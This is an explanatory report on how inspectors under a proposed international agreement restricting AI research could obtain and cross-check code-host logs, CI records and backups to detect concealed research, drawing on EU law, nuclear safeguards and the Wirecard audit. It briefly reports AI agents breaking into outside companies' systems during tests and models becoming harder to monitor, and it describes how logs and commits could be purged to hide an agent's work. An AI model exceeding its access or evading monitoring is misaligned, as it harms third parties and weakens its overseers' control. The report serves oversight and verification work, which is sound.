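The EU's e-Evidence rules require each provider to name a representative in the EU to receive orders, but many countries were slow to pass the necessary laws. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* reports that the Commission sent formal notices to 22 of them in March 2026. *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force*, by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, warns that these gaps don't excuse providers from complying.

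An American provider can also face conflicting laws, because the SCA bars it from giving a customer's content to a foreign government unless an agreement allows it. The provider can object, and a court then weighs the two countries' interests. The EU and the United States were still negotiating such an agreement in June 2026, according to Salgado and colleagues. Until they finish, a European order is more likely to preserve B than to obtain it, because preservation discloses nothing. The provider could still hand over the account and time of the push, since the SCA's ban covers only content.

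### The Commission's powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on a crime. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use them, through its AI Office, against developers of general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

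*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission request any information it needs to check a developer's compliance. The Commission sets the deadline and can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Suppose the Commission asked the hypothetical lab which of its training experiments an agent had run, and the lab based its answer on the rewritten main branch. If a build log later revealed C, the Commission could fine the lab for the answer even if the research itself had been legal.

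If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model and ask for access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access may extend to the model's weights, the machines that host it and everything the developer's employees can see. Some employees are administrators, so the Commission could try to use this rule to read a push log. But it would have to argue that it needed the log to evaluate the model, and nobody has tested that argument.

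The same regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This protects the evaluation but leaves a gap in the logs, and the developer could later blame that gap for a missing entry. The Commission should record exactly when the logging stopped and restarted.

Neither article includes a power to order the preservation of records. The Commission can order urgent interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, but the regulation doesn't mention records among these measures. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, about 20 times as long as GitHub keeps a build log by default. Most of the lab's short-lived records could lawfully expire before the Commission learns of a violation.

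The Commission has started using these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has since sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found those documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

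These cases have exposed a disagreement about how the Act applies to research. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori described the Act as "product legislation", built around putting things on the market. The Commission, however, told Soares that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

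The Act would probably not cover B, even on the Commission's reading. Labs usually run small experiments to find a good learning-rate schedule before they start a large training run. The Act also contains no limit on research by AI agents for the Commission to enforce.

### Which powers could serve a research inspector

The table compares the existing powers. Most of them either require a crime or depend on the lab to supply its own records.

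| Power | Who can use it | Who must comply | Time | Crime required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation request | US agencies | Code hosts and other providers | 90 days, renewable once | Not by statute, but hosts ask for one |
| US search warrant | US police and prosecutors, through a judge | Lab or provider | Weeks | Yes |
| US civil discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Mainly the opposing party | Months | No |
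| CLOUD Act agreement | British and Australian authorities | US providers | Varies | Yes, a serious one |
| European Preservation Order | Judges and prosecutors | Providers serving the EU | 60 days, plus 30 | Yes |
| European Production Order for content | Judges | Providers serving the EU | 10 days or 8 hours | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Model developers | Set in each request | No |

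A government could gain most of these powers by making restricted research a crime. If the offence carried a long enough prison sentence, a European judge could order a code host to produce B within ten days, and an American prosecutor could seek a warrant. Scher expects penalties under an international agreement could include prison.

Criminal powers are a poor fit for routine checks, however, because a warrant requires probable cause, and an inspector who visits every lab twice a year has no particular reason to suspect any of them. Regular inspection needs a power like Article 91, which lets an official request information without suspecting anyone. Its main weakness is that it applies only to the model's developer, so the Commission can use it to get a lab's own push log but not GitHub's copy.

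Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that criticizes the Act's most demanding rules for relying on developers' declarations about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Access to vendors' records would be one way to do that.

### Preserving ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. Other publishers brought similar claims. Two disputes over evidence in the case resemble problems an inspector would face.

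The first concerned ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers wanted as possible evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep all the output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of users, but a district judge upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September, though it had to keep those it had already saved.

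A court can thus order a frontier lab to stop automatic deletion on a very large scale, even when no crime is suspected. Unlike a preservation request under the SCA, the order also covered records that didn't exist yet. If a court can require this for users' private conversations, it is hard to argue that a lab couldn't keep its own push logs, which are far smaller and less personal.

But the order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began, and the conversations that OpenAI had deleted in the meantime were gone. The publishers also had to fight separately for access to what was preserved, and the district judge didn't uphold an order for a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, until January 2026. An agreement on AI research could avoid the first delay by making preservation a standing duty, so that the inspector doesn't have to win an order after a dispute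 has started.

### Lost search results on OpenAI's machines

The second dispute, in 2024, concerned supervised inspection. OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data for the publishers' articles, but only on virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) that OpenAI provided. By 14 November, the experts and lawyers had spent over 150 hours searching. That day, OpenAI engineers erased their programs and results from one of the machines.

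OpenAI recovered much of the data, but the original folders and many file names were missing. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they could not use the recovered files to work out where OpenAI had used the articles, and that their experts had to redo a week's work. They also said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change in the machine's settings that the publishers had requested, and denied that any files had been lost.

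Supervised inspection is attractive because the lab's secrets never leave its premises. But in this case, the company under examination also controlled the only copy of the examiners' results. An inspector who found C in a lab's backup and saved it only on the lab's machine would run the same risk of losing it, and couldn't easily tell whether a loss was accidental or deliberate.

If the experts had listed every file's name, folder and hash each evening and kept the list elsewhere, they could have hashed the recovered files and used the list to restore their names. If a lab objects that file names can reveal secrets, the inspector could encrypt the list or leave it in a sealed safe on the site. An agreement should also let inspectors bring their own machine, which the lab may examine before the visit but not change afterwards.

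### A draft agreement to restrict AI research

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and restrict research into better training methods, whether done by people or AI agents. No government has adopted it.

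Article VIII divides restricted research into two classes. Countries must prohibit the more dangerous class. They must monitor the other and make it available to an international technical body for review. Article IX covers verification. It requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and penalises violations, and it suggests three methods for international checks:

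- interviews with people who have worked on restricted topics or work on related ones
- monitoring where those people are employed
- American and Chinese auditors based inside selected organisations

Article IX doesn't mention code, logs or any other records. It gives auditors no express right to read a push log and doesn't require labs to keep one. Its list of methods is open-ended, so the technical body could add a right to see records, and an auditor inside a lab would presumably ask for them anyway. The listed methods suit research done by people. An interviewer can ask Keller what she worked on in March, but agent-17 may have no memory of its work that month, so records become more important as agents do more of the research.

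Article X allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of their request, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Those searches would stop somebody from driving away with a rack of AI chips, but not an administrator from purging B and clearing the push log, which takes minutes. The draft forbids deliberate concealment from "national technical means", such as satellites, but has no similar rule against deleting files. An agreement could fix this by requiring records to be preserved from the moment inspectors request access.

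### Recordkeeping in Scher's catalogue

Scher considers records more directly in the 2026 catalogue, which lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on AI research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of known AI chips, and three at preventing dangerous models and methods from spreading.

One of the twelve is "recordkeeping and disclosure on request". A lab would have to keep records of important activities, such as meeting notes, code changes and the jobs it runs on its computers, and give inspectors whichever ones they request. Inspectors could also compare the records with what they can observe, such as the lab's products. If a lab released a model that was much cheaper to run but had no record of the research behind it, inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation.

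Scher thinks recordkeeping would be easier to set up than resident auditors and more acceptable to labs, but would give weaker evidence. The closest precedent for auditors is the US nuclear regulator, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher ranks the methods in each group by weighing cost against benefit, and puts auditors second of twelve and recordkeeping tenth.

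That ranking seems fair for records that only the lab controls, because the lab can leave something out when it decides what to write down, when it stores the records and when it picks out what the inspector asked for. The ranking would be too low if the lab also had to send signed hashes of its code to outsiders and its vendors had to answer the inspector directly, because Keller's force push would then be hard to hide.

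Auditors and records also work better together. An auditor in the lab on Monday may hear about agent-17's search program in conversation but can't read 30,000 changes a day. Scher's first choice for declared organisations is to have an AI review all their code and report only possible violations. The AI could read every change, but the inspector would need a complete record of pushes to know that the lab had shown it all of them.

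Scher also suggests international search warrants for suspected violations, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. Researchers write down their ideas and results because they need them later, so a search has a good chance of finding something. A lab that has carefully cleaned its repository might still have C's hash in somebody's notes.

### Access to records under weapons treaties

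Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors may interview staff and examine the documents and records they consider relevant to their mission. But at plants that make chemicals on the treaty's third list, which have large commercial uses, inspectors may see records only if they and the host country agree that it would help.

The nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go further by also requiring that records be kept. Under the standard agreement, nuclear plants must keep accounting and operating records for at least five years, and inspectors compare them with what the country has reported. A similar rule for AI would help more than any search power with the problem of logs that are kept for only seven days.

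The treaties also allow inspections at short notice. In countries that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to see other places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead require its own council to approve each inspection by consensus. That council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own labs.

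The chemical treaty's procedure would be too slow for digital records. A country can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into the site. Inspectors may still find traces of chemicals in a pipe or the soil after four days, but an administrator could use that time to delete backups and run a cleanup. As Scher notes, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure works.

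The host country may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. These precautions are sensible at a chemical plant, where inspectors mostly need to see tanks and take samples, but at an AI lab, logging off the computers would hide nearly everything the inspectors came to see. An agreement on AI research would need a different compromise, such as letting inspectors see all the hashes and accounts in a log but only selected pieces of code.

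### Objections to giving inspectors access

Labs would worry most about trade secrets. A few lines describing a better training method can be very valuable, and an inspector can remember them without copying anything. One reply is that regulators already handle such secrets. IAEA staff must keep commercial information confidential and can face criminal penalties for leaks. Under the Commission's rules for AI Act cases, only named outside lawyers and experts may see other companies' unredacted documents on behalf of a developer under investigation. These lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or a rival within three years of the case.

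Scher and colleagues also require inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But under another clause, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American lab's code would be safe from a Chinese competitor only if the inspectors never sent it to the technical body. Inspectors could satisfy both clauses by examining code at the lab and reporting only the result.

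A store of several labs' code would attract spies. Inspectors can reduce this risk by leaving the code where it is and taking away only hashes, but they then depend on the lab's machines. For preservation, the custodian can keep the records in its own locked storage, so the inspector doesn't need a copy.

Push logs and agent transcripts also contain personal information. They can reveal when Keller works, how often she makes mistakes and what she says to an agent. The New York Times case suggests ways to limit the intrusion, such as removing names and releasing a sample. An inspector could start with account numbers and ask for a name only after finding a suspicious entry. This protects employees reasonably well in a routine check, but names would have to be disclosed in any case that depended on whether a person or an agent did the work.

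Scher concedes the more serious danger that a government could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. The proposed remedies are automated reviews that involve a person only when they find something, and warrants that need an international judge's approval. Neither would restrain a government that ignored the judge, so the risk depends heavily on which country the lab is in.

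Finally, a lab could store its records with a vendor in a country outside the agreement, where the inspector has no authority. The 2025 version of GitHub's guidelines refers foreign police to the US Department of Justice, and a vendor in a non-member state could similarly refer an inspector elsewhere. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council can ask a non-member country for information but can't compel it to reply.

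The EU's e-Evidence rules require every provider that serves European customers to name a representative in the EU, whom the authorities can fine. This works because vendors want access to a large market, and a coalition including the United States and China would have even more leverage. The agreement could also require the lab to use only vendors that have promised in their contracts to preserve records and answer the inspector. Moving code to any other vendor would then itself be a violation, whatever the code contained.

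## Comparing the records to find what was removed

An inspector with the right powers may obtain a push log from the code host, a list of test runs, some reviews and a backup, each in its own format. Any one of these records can look ordinary by itself. The inspector can detect Keller's force push by comparing them with the repository and finding a hash in them that the repository no longer has.

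Matching the records is easy because a commit has the same hash in every system that recorded it. Most of the work is preparing the lists and finding out which missing commits disappeared for ordinary reasons.

### The comparison step by step

1. Fix the period and the scope. The inspector chooses the dates and repositories and asks every custodian to preserve its records on the same day. The request has to cover the repository too, or the lab could change it during the comparison.
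2. Collect the hashes, times and accounts from each record, noting where each entry came from. GitHub Actions normally tests a pull request on a temporary merge with main, which has its own hash and never joins a branch. For these tests, the inspector should note the latest commit of the pull request instead.
3. Correct the clocks and match the accounts.
4. List every hash that is in at least one record but that no branch or tag in the repository leads to.
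5. Explain the routine removals, such as squashed pull requests and deleted branches.
6. Demand the content of the remaining commits from the lab and from any vendor that may have a copy.
7. Recompute each commit's hash from the content, to check that nobody has altered it.

Some records, such as GitHub's Git events, have no hash, so the inspector has to match them by time and account for clock errors. Suppose the host logged agent-17's push at 10:02:10, but the CI server logged that it began testing C at 10:01:50. A server can't test a commit before it arrives, so at least one clock is wrong. The inspector can estimate the error from the hundreds of other pushes that both systems recorded. Time zones can cause bigger errors. A log in California time is eight hours behind UTC at the start of March and seven hours behind at the end, because the clocks go forward in between. The dates inside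 a commit don't help, since anyone can set them.

The same agent may be agent-17 on the code host, a service account in the experiment tracker and a numbered user on the training cluster. The lab has to supply most of the table that matches these names, but the inspector can test it. If the same service account repeatedly starts a run of a commit a minute after agent-17 pushes it, the two names probably refer to the same agent.

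In step 4, the inspector should search every branch, including those outside the period. Of the 8.7 million root commits that Rapaport and colleagues examined, 866,113 were unchanged and had only moved to a different branch. Somebody had split another 763,369 into several new commits, which removed the old hashes but kept the files in the repository.

### An invented month of commits

Suppose the custodians at the hypothetical lab preserved their records on 2 April. The inspector compares the commits that the CI server tested in March with those in the repository:

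| | Commits |
|---|---|
| Tested by the CI server | 1,150 |
| Still in the repository | 1,060 |
| Absent | 90 |
| Explained by reviews | 74 |
| Explained by deleted branches | 10 |
| Left to pursue | 6 |

The lab squashes each pull request into a single commit when merging. For 74 of the absent commits, the inspector finds a pull request that lists the commit and a squashed commit on main that replaced it. Another 10 were on branches that researchers deleted after finishing an experiment, and the host's activity page shows who deleted each branch.

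The inspector asks the lab for the remaining six commits by hash, and the lab restores four of them from a backup. One is C. The other three contain a password that an engineer had committed by mistake, and the lab has a security report from the day it removed those three. This kind of removal is common. Rapaport and colleagues found that developers of about 75,000 public repositories had removed files with names suggesting keys, passwords or similar secrets.

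Before reading C, the inspector recomputes its hash from the content the lab supplied. The hash matches, and C's parent link points to B, which does not appear in the CI records.

One of the other two commits is in a repository outside the agreed scope, where an engineer had moved a small project. The lab can't find the last one and doesn't know what happened to it.

The 84 explained commits also need some checking. If agent-17 had opened pull request 212 instead of pushing to main, C would look like any early version that its author had improved before merging. The inspector would discover the missing program only by comparing the code in C and D, after setting aside colleagues' updates to main. Deleted branches need even more care, because the deletion explains why the commits are absent but doesn't show whether the research was allowed. The inspector should read all 10 commits from deleted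 branches and a random selection of the other 74.

### How nuclear inspectors compare accounts

Nuclear inspectors have long experience with explanations that balance the books. A plant that wants to hide missing uranium can record it as waste or as a loss in processing. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" if nobody has verified them. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the difference between what a plant's accounts say it should have and what it actually has:

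MUF = (beginning stock + additions − removals) − ending stock

At plants that handle powders or liquids, a small difference is normal because no measurement is exact. Where inspectors count whole items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and they investigate any other result.

An inspector can also detect missing commits by counting. Suppose main had 500 commits on Sunday. Agent-17 added three on Monday and Keller added one on Friday, so with no recorded removals there should be 504. A clone made on Saturday has only 502, because it contains A and D but not B and C. The inspector can therefore tell that commits are missing before comparing any hashes. This method requires a log of the number of commits in each push, which GitLab records but GitHub's push log doesn't.

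Keller could reconcile these records by adding an entry for the removal of two commits "containing a password". The inspector would have to see the commits, or at least the security report, before accepting the entry.

The IAEA also compares accounts from both ends of a shipment. If the sender reports 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the "shipper/receiver difference" is 5 kg. At a lab, the code host acts as the shipper and the CI server as the receiver. Each push the host sends for testing should match a test of the same hash in the CI server's log, and an unmatched entry in either log needs an explanation.

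Matching can be laborious when two sets of records share no identifier. *Best Reporting Practices for Transit Matching*, by Gilligan, Oakberg and Snow, says the IAEA receives reports of about 900,000 nuclear transactions a year, including some 500,000 transfers. Its software automatically matches about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. Comparing a push log with CI records should be more like matching domestic transfers, because both contain commit hashes. Matching a cloud company's bill to training runs could be more like matching international transfers, since a bill has no commit hashes.

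The agency sometimes compares records before the evidence becomes hard to reach. One type of monitoring system allows an irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel, only after matching the operator's declarations with data from inspection equipment. An agreement on AI research could similarly forbid a lab from purging unreachable commits until the inspector has compared the month's records. Routine cleanup would then no longer destroy evidence, though the lab would need some extra storage.

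### What auditors learned from Wirecard

Two records can match and still be wrong if the same people supplied both. Financial auditors try to prevent this through confirmation, which means asking an outside party, such as a bank, to verify information in a company's accounts. The current US standard, *AS 2310* (2023) from the audit regulator PCAOB, requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies directly. An unsigned reply or one from an unexpected address is a warning sign, and a missing reply doesn't count as agreement. The auditor also can't send requests through an intermediary whose controls the company could override.

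Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen when confirmations don't come from the right party. It went insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held by a third party in escrow accounts in Asia, did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

In its *Public Notice* (2023), the Irish audit regulator IAASA examined the accounts of one subsidiary. At the end of 2017, the subsidiary reported €347.2 million in cash, of which €327.5 million was supposedly in escrow. The auditor had confirmations from the escrow agent and a business partner, but none from the bank where the money was meant to be. The auditor noted that the escrow agent's figure was €34.3 million higher than the company's, but the file contained no bank statement or other evidence that could have resolved the difference.

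Wirecard's supervisory board later hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) states that about €1 billion in payments to escrow accounts had no support except the trustee's confirmations. The trustee had ended its contract with Wirecard and no longer answered the company's questions. Almost all the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the disputed revenues existed.

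In June 2020, two Asian banks told the auditor EY that they could not assign the account numbers, as *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020) reported. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) later fined an audit firm, which The Independent identified as EY's German arm, €500,000 for breaches of duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits and barred it from taking on new audits of certain companies for two years. A court is due to give its verdict in the criminal case against Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

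An inspector who asks a lab's administrator to download GitHub's logs is in much the same position as the auditor who relied on the escrow agent. The entries may be genuine, but somebody could have removed a few before passing them on. A screenshot of the logs is even weaker evidence. The inspector should request the logs directly from GitHub, provided the law or the lab's consent allows it.

The PCAOB notes that a "blank form", which asks the outside party to fill in the figure, may give more reliable evidence than one that states the figure and asks whether it is correct. Similarly, the inspector could ask GitHub for every push to main that week instead of asking whether Keller pushed D on Friday. Blank forms take more effort to answer and auditors get fewer replies to them, so an agreement should oblige vendors to respond.

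If the inspector has commit C's hash from a reliable source, they can use it to test whatever a dishonest lab supplies, whereas KPMG had no similar way to test a scanned bank letter.

### Estimating what every record missed

Comparing the records reveals only removals that left a trace in at least one of them. If two records overlap, the inspector can also estimate how many removed commits appear in neither.

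Suppose that in a smaller repository the CI records contain 60 removed commits and the nightly backups contain 45. Of these, 36 are in both, so the inspector has seen 60 + 45 − 36 = 69 different commits. The CI records caught 36 of the 45 in the backups, or 80%. If they also caught 80% of all removed commits, the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The usual formula gives the same result:

estimated total = 60 × 45 / 36 = 75

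About six commits would therefore be missing from both records. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives a formula for this number, which is the number found only in the first record times the number found only in the second, divided by the number found in both. Here that is 24 × 9 / 36 = 6. With counts this small, the usual margin of error on the total is about seven either way, so the number of unseen commits could be anywhere from zero to about a dozen.

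Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Statisticians use it to estimate how many people a census missed. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to deaths in the Gaza conflict and lists the simple version's assumptions. The population must not change between the two captures, every member must have the same chance of capture, the two captures must be independent, and the records must be matched correctly.

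Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend at a lab. Suppose developers removed 100 commits, and one administrator then purged 25 of them from both the CI records and the backups. Of the other 75, 60 (80%) appear in the CI records, 45 (60%) appear in the backups, and 36 appear in both. These counts are the same as in the earlier example, so the estimate is still 75 and misses all 25 purged commits.

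If the administrator could purge only the CI records, the backups would still have 60 of the 100 commits. The overlap would stay at 36, and the estimate would be the correct total, 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. The method therefore works much better with records that different parties control, such as the lab's backups and a vendor's push log.

*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) calls dependence that arises from communication between two lists "source correlation". Lists can also be dependent without communication, because some commits last longer than others. A commit that stayed on a branch for a week is likely to be in both the backups and the nightly tests, whereas one that lasted ten minutes may be in neither. According to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), such differences between commits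 bias the estimate when they affect both lists, but not when they affect only one of two otherwise independent lists.

Bad matching usually raises the estimate instead. If one system abbreviated its hashes and the inspector overlooked six of the 36 matches, the estimate would rise from 75 to 60 × 45 / 30 = 90. Full commit hashes mostly avoid this problem. When the records lack them, the inspector could use methods that allow for matching errors, such as those in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024).

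A third record lets the inspector estimate how strongly the records in each pair depend on each other, but an administrator who can purge all three can still hide commits from the calculation. The estimate of removed commits also includes routine removals, so it can justify looking for another record but cannot show that the lab broke the agreement.

### Sampling the merges

Software can compare every hash, but somebody still has to read code to decide whether it breaks the agreement. At 30,000 merges a day, Anthropic's peak in September, a team of inspectors could read only a sample. If they check 3,000 at random, each violation has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. With 30 violations, the chance of missing them all is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the inspectors have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. With only three violations, that chance falls to 27%.

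The IAEA uses a formula for the opposite problem, finding how many items to check for a chosen probability of success:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the acceptable probability of missing them all. The agency commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. For 30,000 merges, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Violations | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
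|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 223 | 686 | 2,217 |
| 3 | 2,151 | 6,189 | 16,076 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

A nuclear inspector can calculate D, the minimum number of containers a country would have to take material from, using the amount it would need to divert and the amount in each container. Code has no such minimum, because a single merge could contain a complete program for automated research. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for one serious violation, though it works better against a lab that breaks the rules routinely.

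These figures also assume that an inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half, the probability of finding at least one of 30 violations falls from 96% to 79%, and the probability of finding at least one of three falls from 27% to 14%. False alarms add to the burden. At the rate of around 1% that the IAEA generally accepts, a check of 3,000 merges would flag about 30 legitimate ones, while the sample would contain, on average, three of the 30 real violations.

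Inspectors can improve their chances by looking where violations are most likely. Suppose 4,000 of the merges changed training code, and all three violations are among them. If the inspectors make their 3,000 checks there, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. They would still need to check a few merges elsewhere, or the lab could hide a violation by putting the code in another folder.

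The inspectors, not the lab, must also choose the sample. They should draw it from a push log or another list that includes removed commits. No sample from Saturday's main branch, however large, could contain B.

### Innocent gaps

Records disappear for many reasons besides concealment, and the pattern of what is missing often helps to tell them apart:

| Cause | Typical pattern | What to check |
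|---|---|---|
| Expired logs | Everything before a certain date is missing | The retention setting and when someone last changed it |
| Outage | One system has nothing for a few hours while others carry on | Incident reports and the other systems' logs |
| Migration | The gap begins or ends on the day of the move | The old server and the table of old and new identifiers |
| Selective deletion | A few entries are missing among others from the same day | Deletion events, gaps in numbering and copies elsewhere |

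Suppose the host's log shows 12 pushes in March that the CI server never tested. Eleven came within two hours on a Tuesday, when the server was down according to the lab's incident report. The outage is a convincing explanation for those eleven, especially if they came from many people and programs. The twelfth came two days later, between two pushes that the server tested normally, so the inspector has a reason to ask about it.

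An innocent reason for missing records can still benefit the lab. Wirecard had its own transaction data for the disputed business only after moving to a new system in 2019, so KPMG had to rely on outside partners for earlier years. A lab could create a similar gap by scheduling a migration or shortening a retention period soon after the research it wants to hide. The inspector should ask who approved the decision and compare its date with the date of the missing work.

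### What a missing record proves

A missing record is evidence of concealment only to the extent that concealment makes the gap more likely. A log that expired on schedule would be missing whether or not anyone hid anything, so its absence is not evidence of concealment.

A missing build log is stronger evidence of deliberate deletion if its expiry date has not passed. For illustration, if honest labs lose 5% of such logs by accident and a lab hiding research deletes 50% of the relevant ones, a relevant log is ten times as likely to be missing at the dishonest lab. An inspector who had thought there was a 1% chance that the lab was hiding something would then raise that to about 9%, which justifies more questions but not an accusation. A second missing log would raise the figure much further if it had a separate cause, but hardly at all if the same disk failure had destroyed both.

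The commit that the lab couldn't find in March is a harder case. Its hash in the CI records is good evidence that it existed, and its absence from the repository shows that someone or something removed it. The inspector can't tell whether it contained an experiment or a spelling correction. Treating it as a violation would punish labs for ordinary mistakes, but ignoring it would reward a lab for destroying the commit as well as removing it from the branch.

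If IAEA inspectors can't resolve a discrepancy in the records, they may conclude that nuclear material is unaccountably missing. A country's refusal to give them access they are entitled to is a possible "anomaly", whatever the country was hiding. An agreement on AI research could treat a lab's failure to keep a required record as a separate, lesser violation that leads to closer inspection, so the inspector would not have to prove what the commit contained.

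Finding no discrepancy is also weak evidence that nothing was removed if the records are incomplete. KPMG could not disprove Wirecard's revenues in April 2020, but that did not show they were real. Before reporting that a lab removed nothing, an inspector should state which systems and dates the comparison covered and which of the records the lab could have changed.

### A matching commit and its author

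A match between C and the hash in the CI log shows that the lab had exactly this code in March, but not who wrote it. If Keller had typed her own name into B before the agent's first push, C would still match the log even though B named the wrong author.

The account named in the push log is better evidence, but the same mistake can appear in several records. Suppose agent-17 had pushed with Keller's key. The host would record the push as Keller's, send her username to the CI server in a webhook and include it in a notification email. The inspector would then have three records naming Keller, but because all three depend on the same login, they would be no more reliable about who pushed than the push log alone.

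To find out who wrote B, the inspector needs records that don't depend on that login, such as the agent's transcript. Records of the model's use might show that an agent generated thousands of lines in the hour before the commit, but a person may have asked it to type up a finished design. A transcript in which the agent chooses the experiments without instructions from Keller would be much stronger evidence that the agent planned the research.
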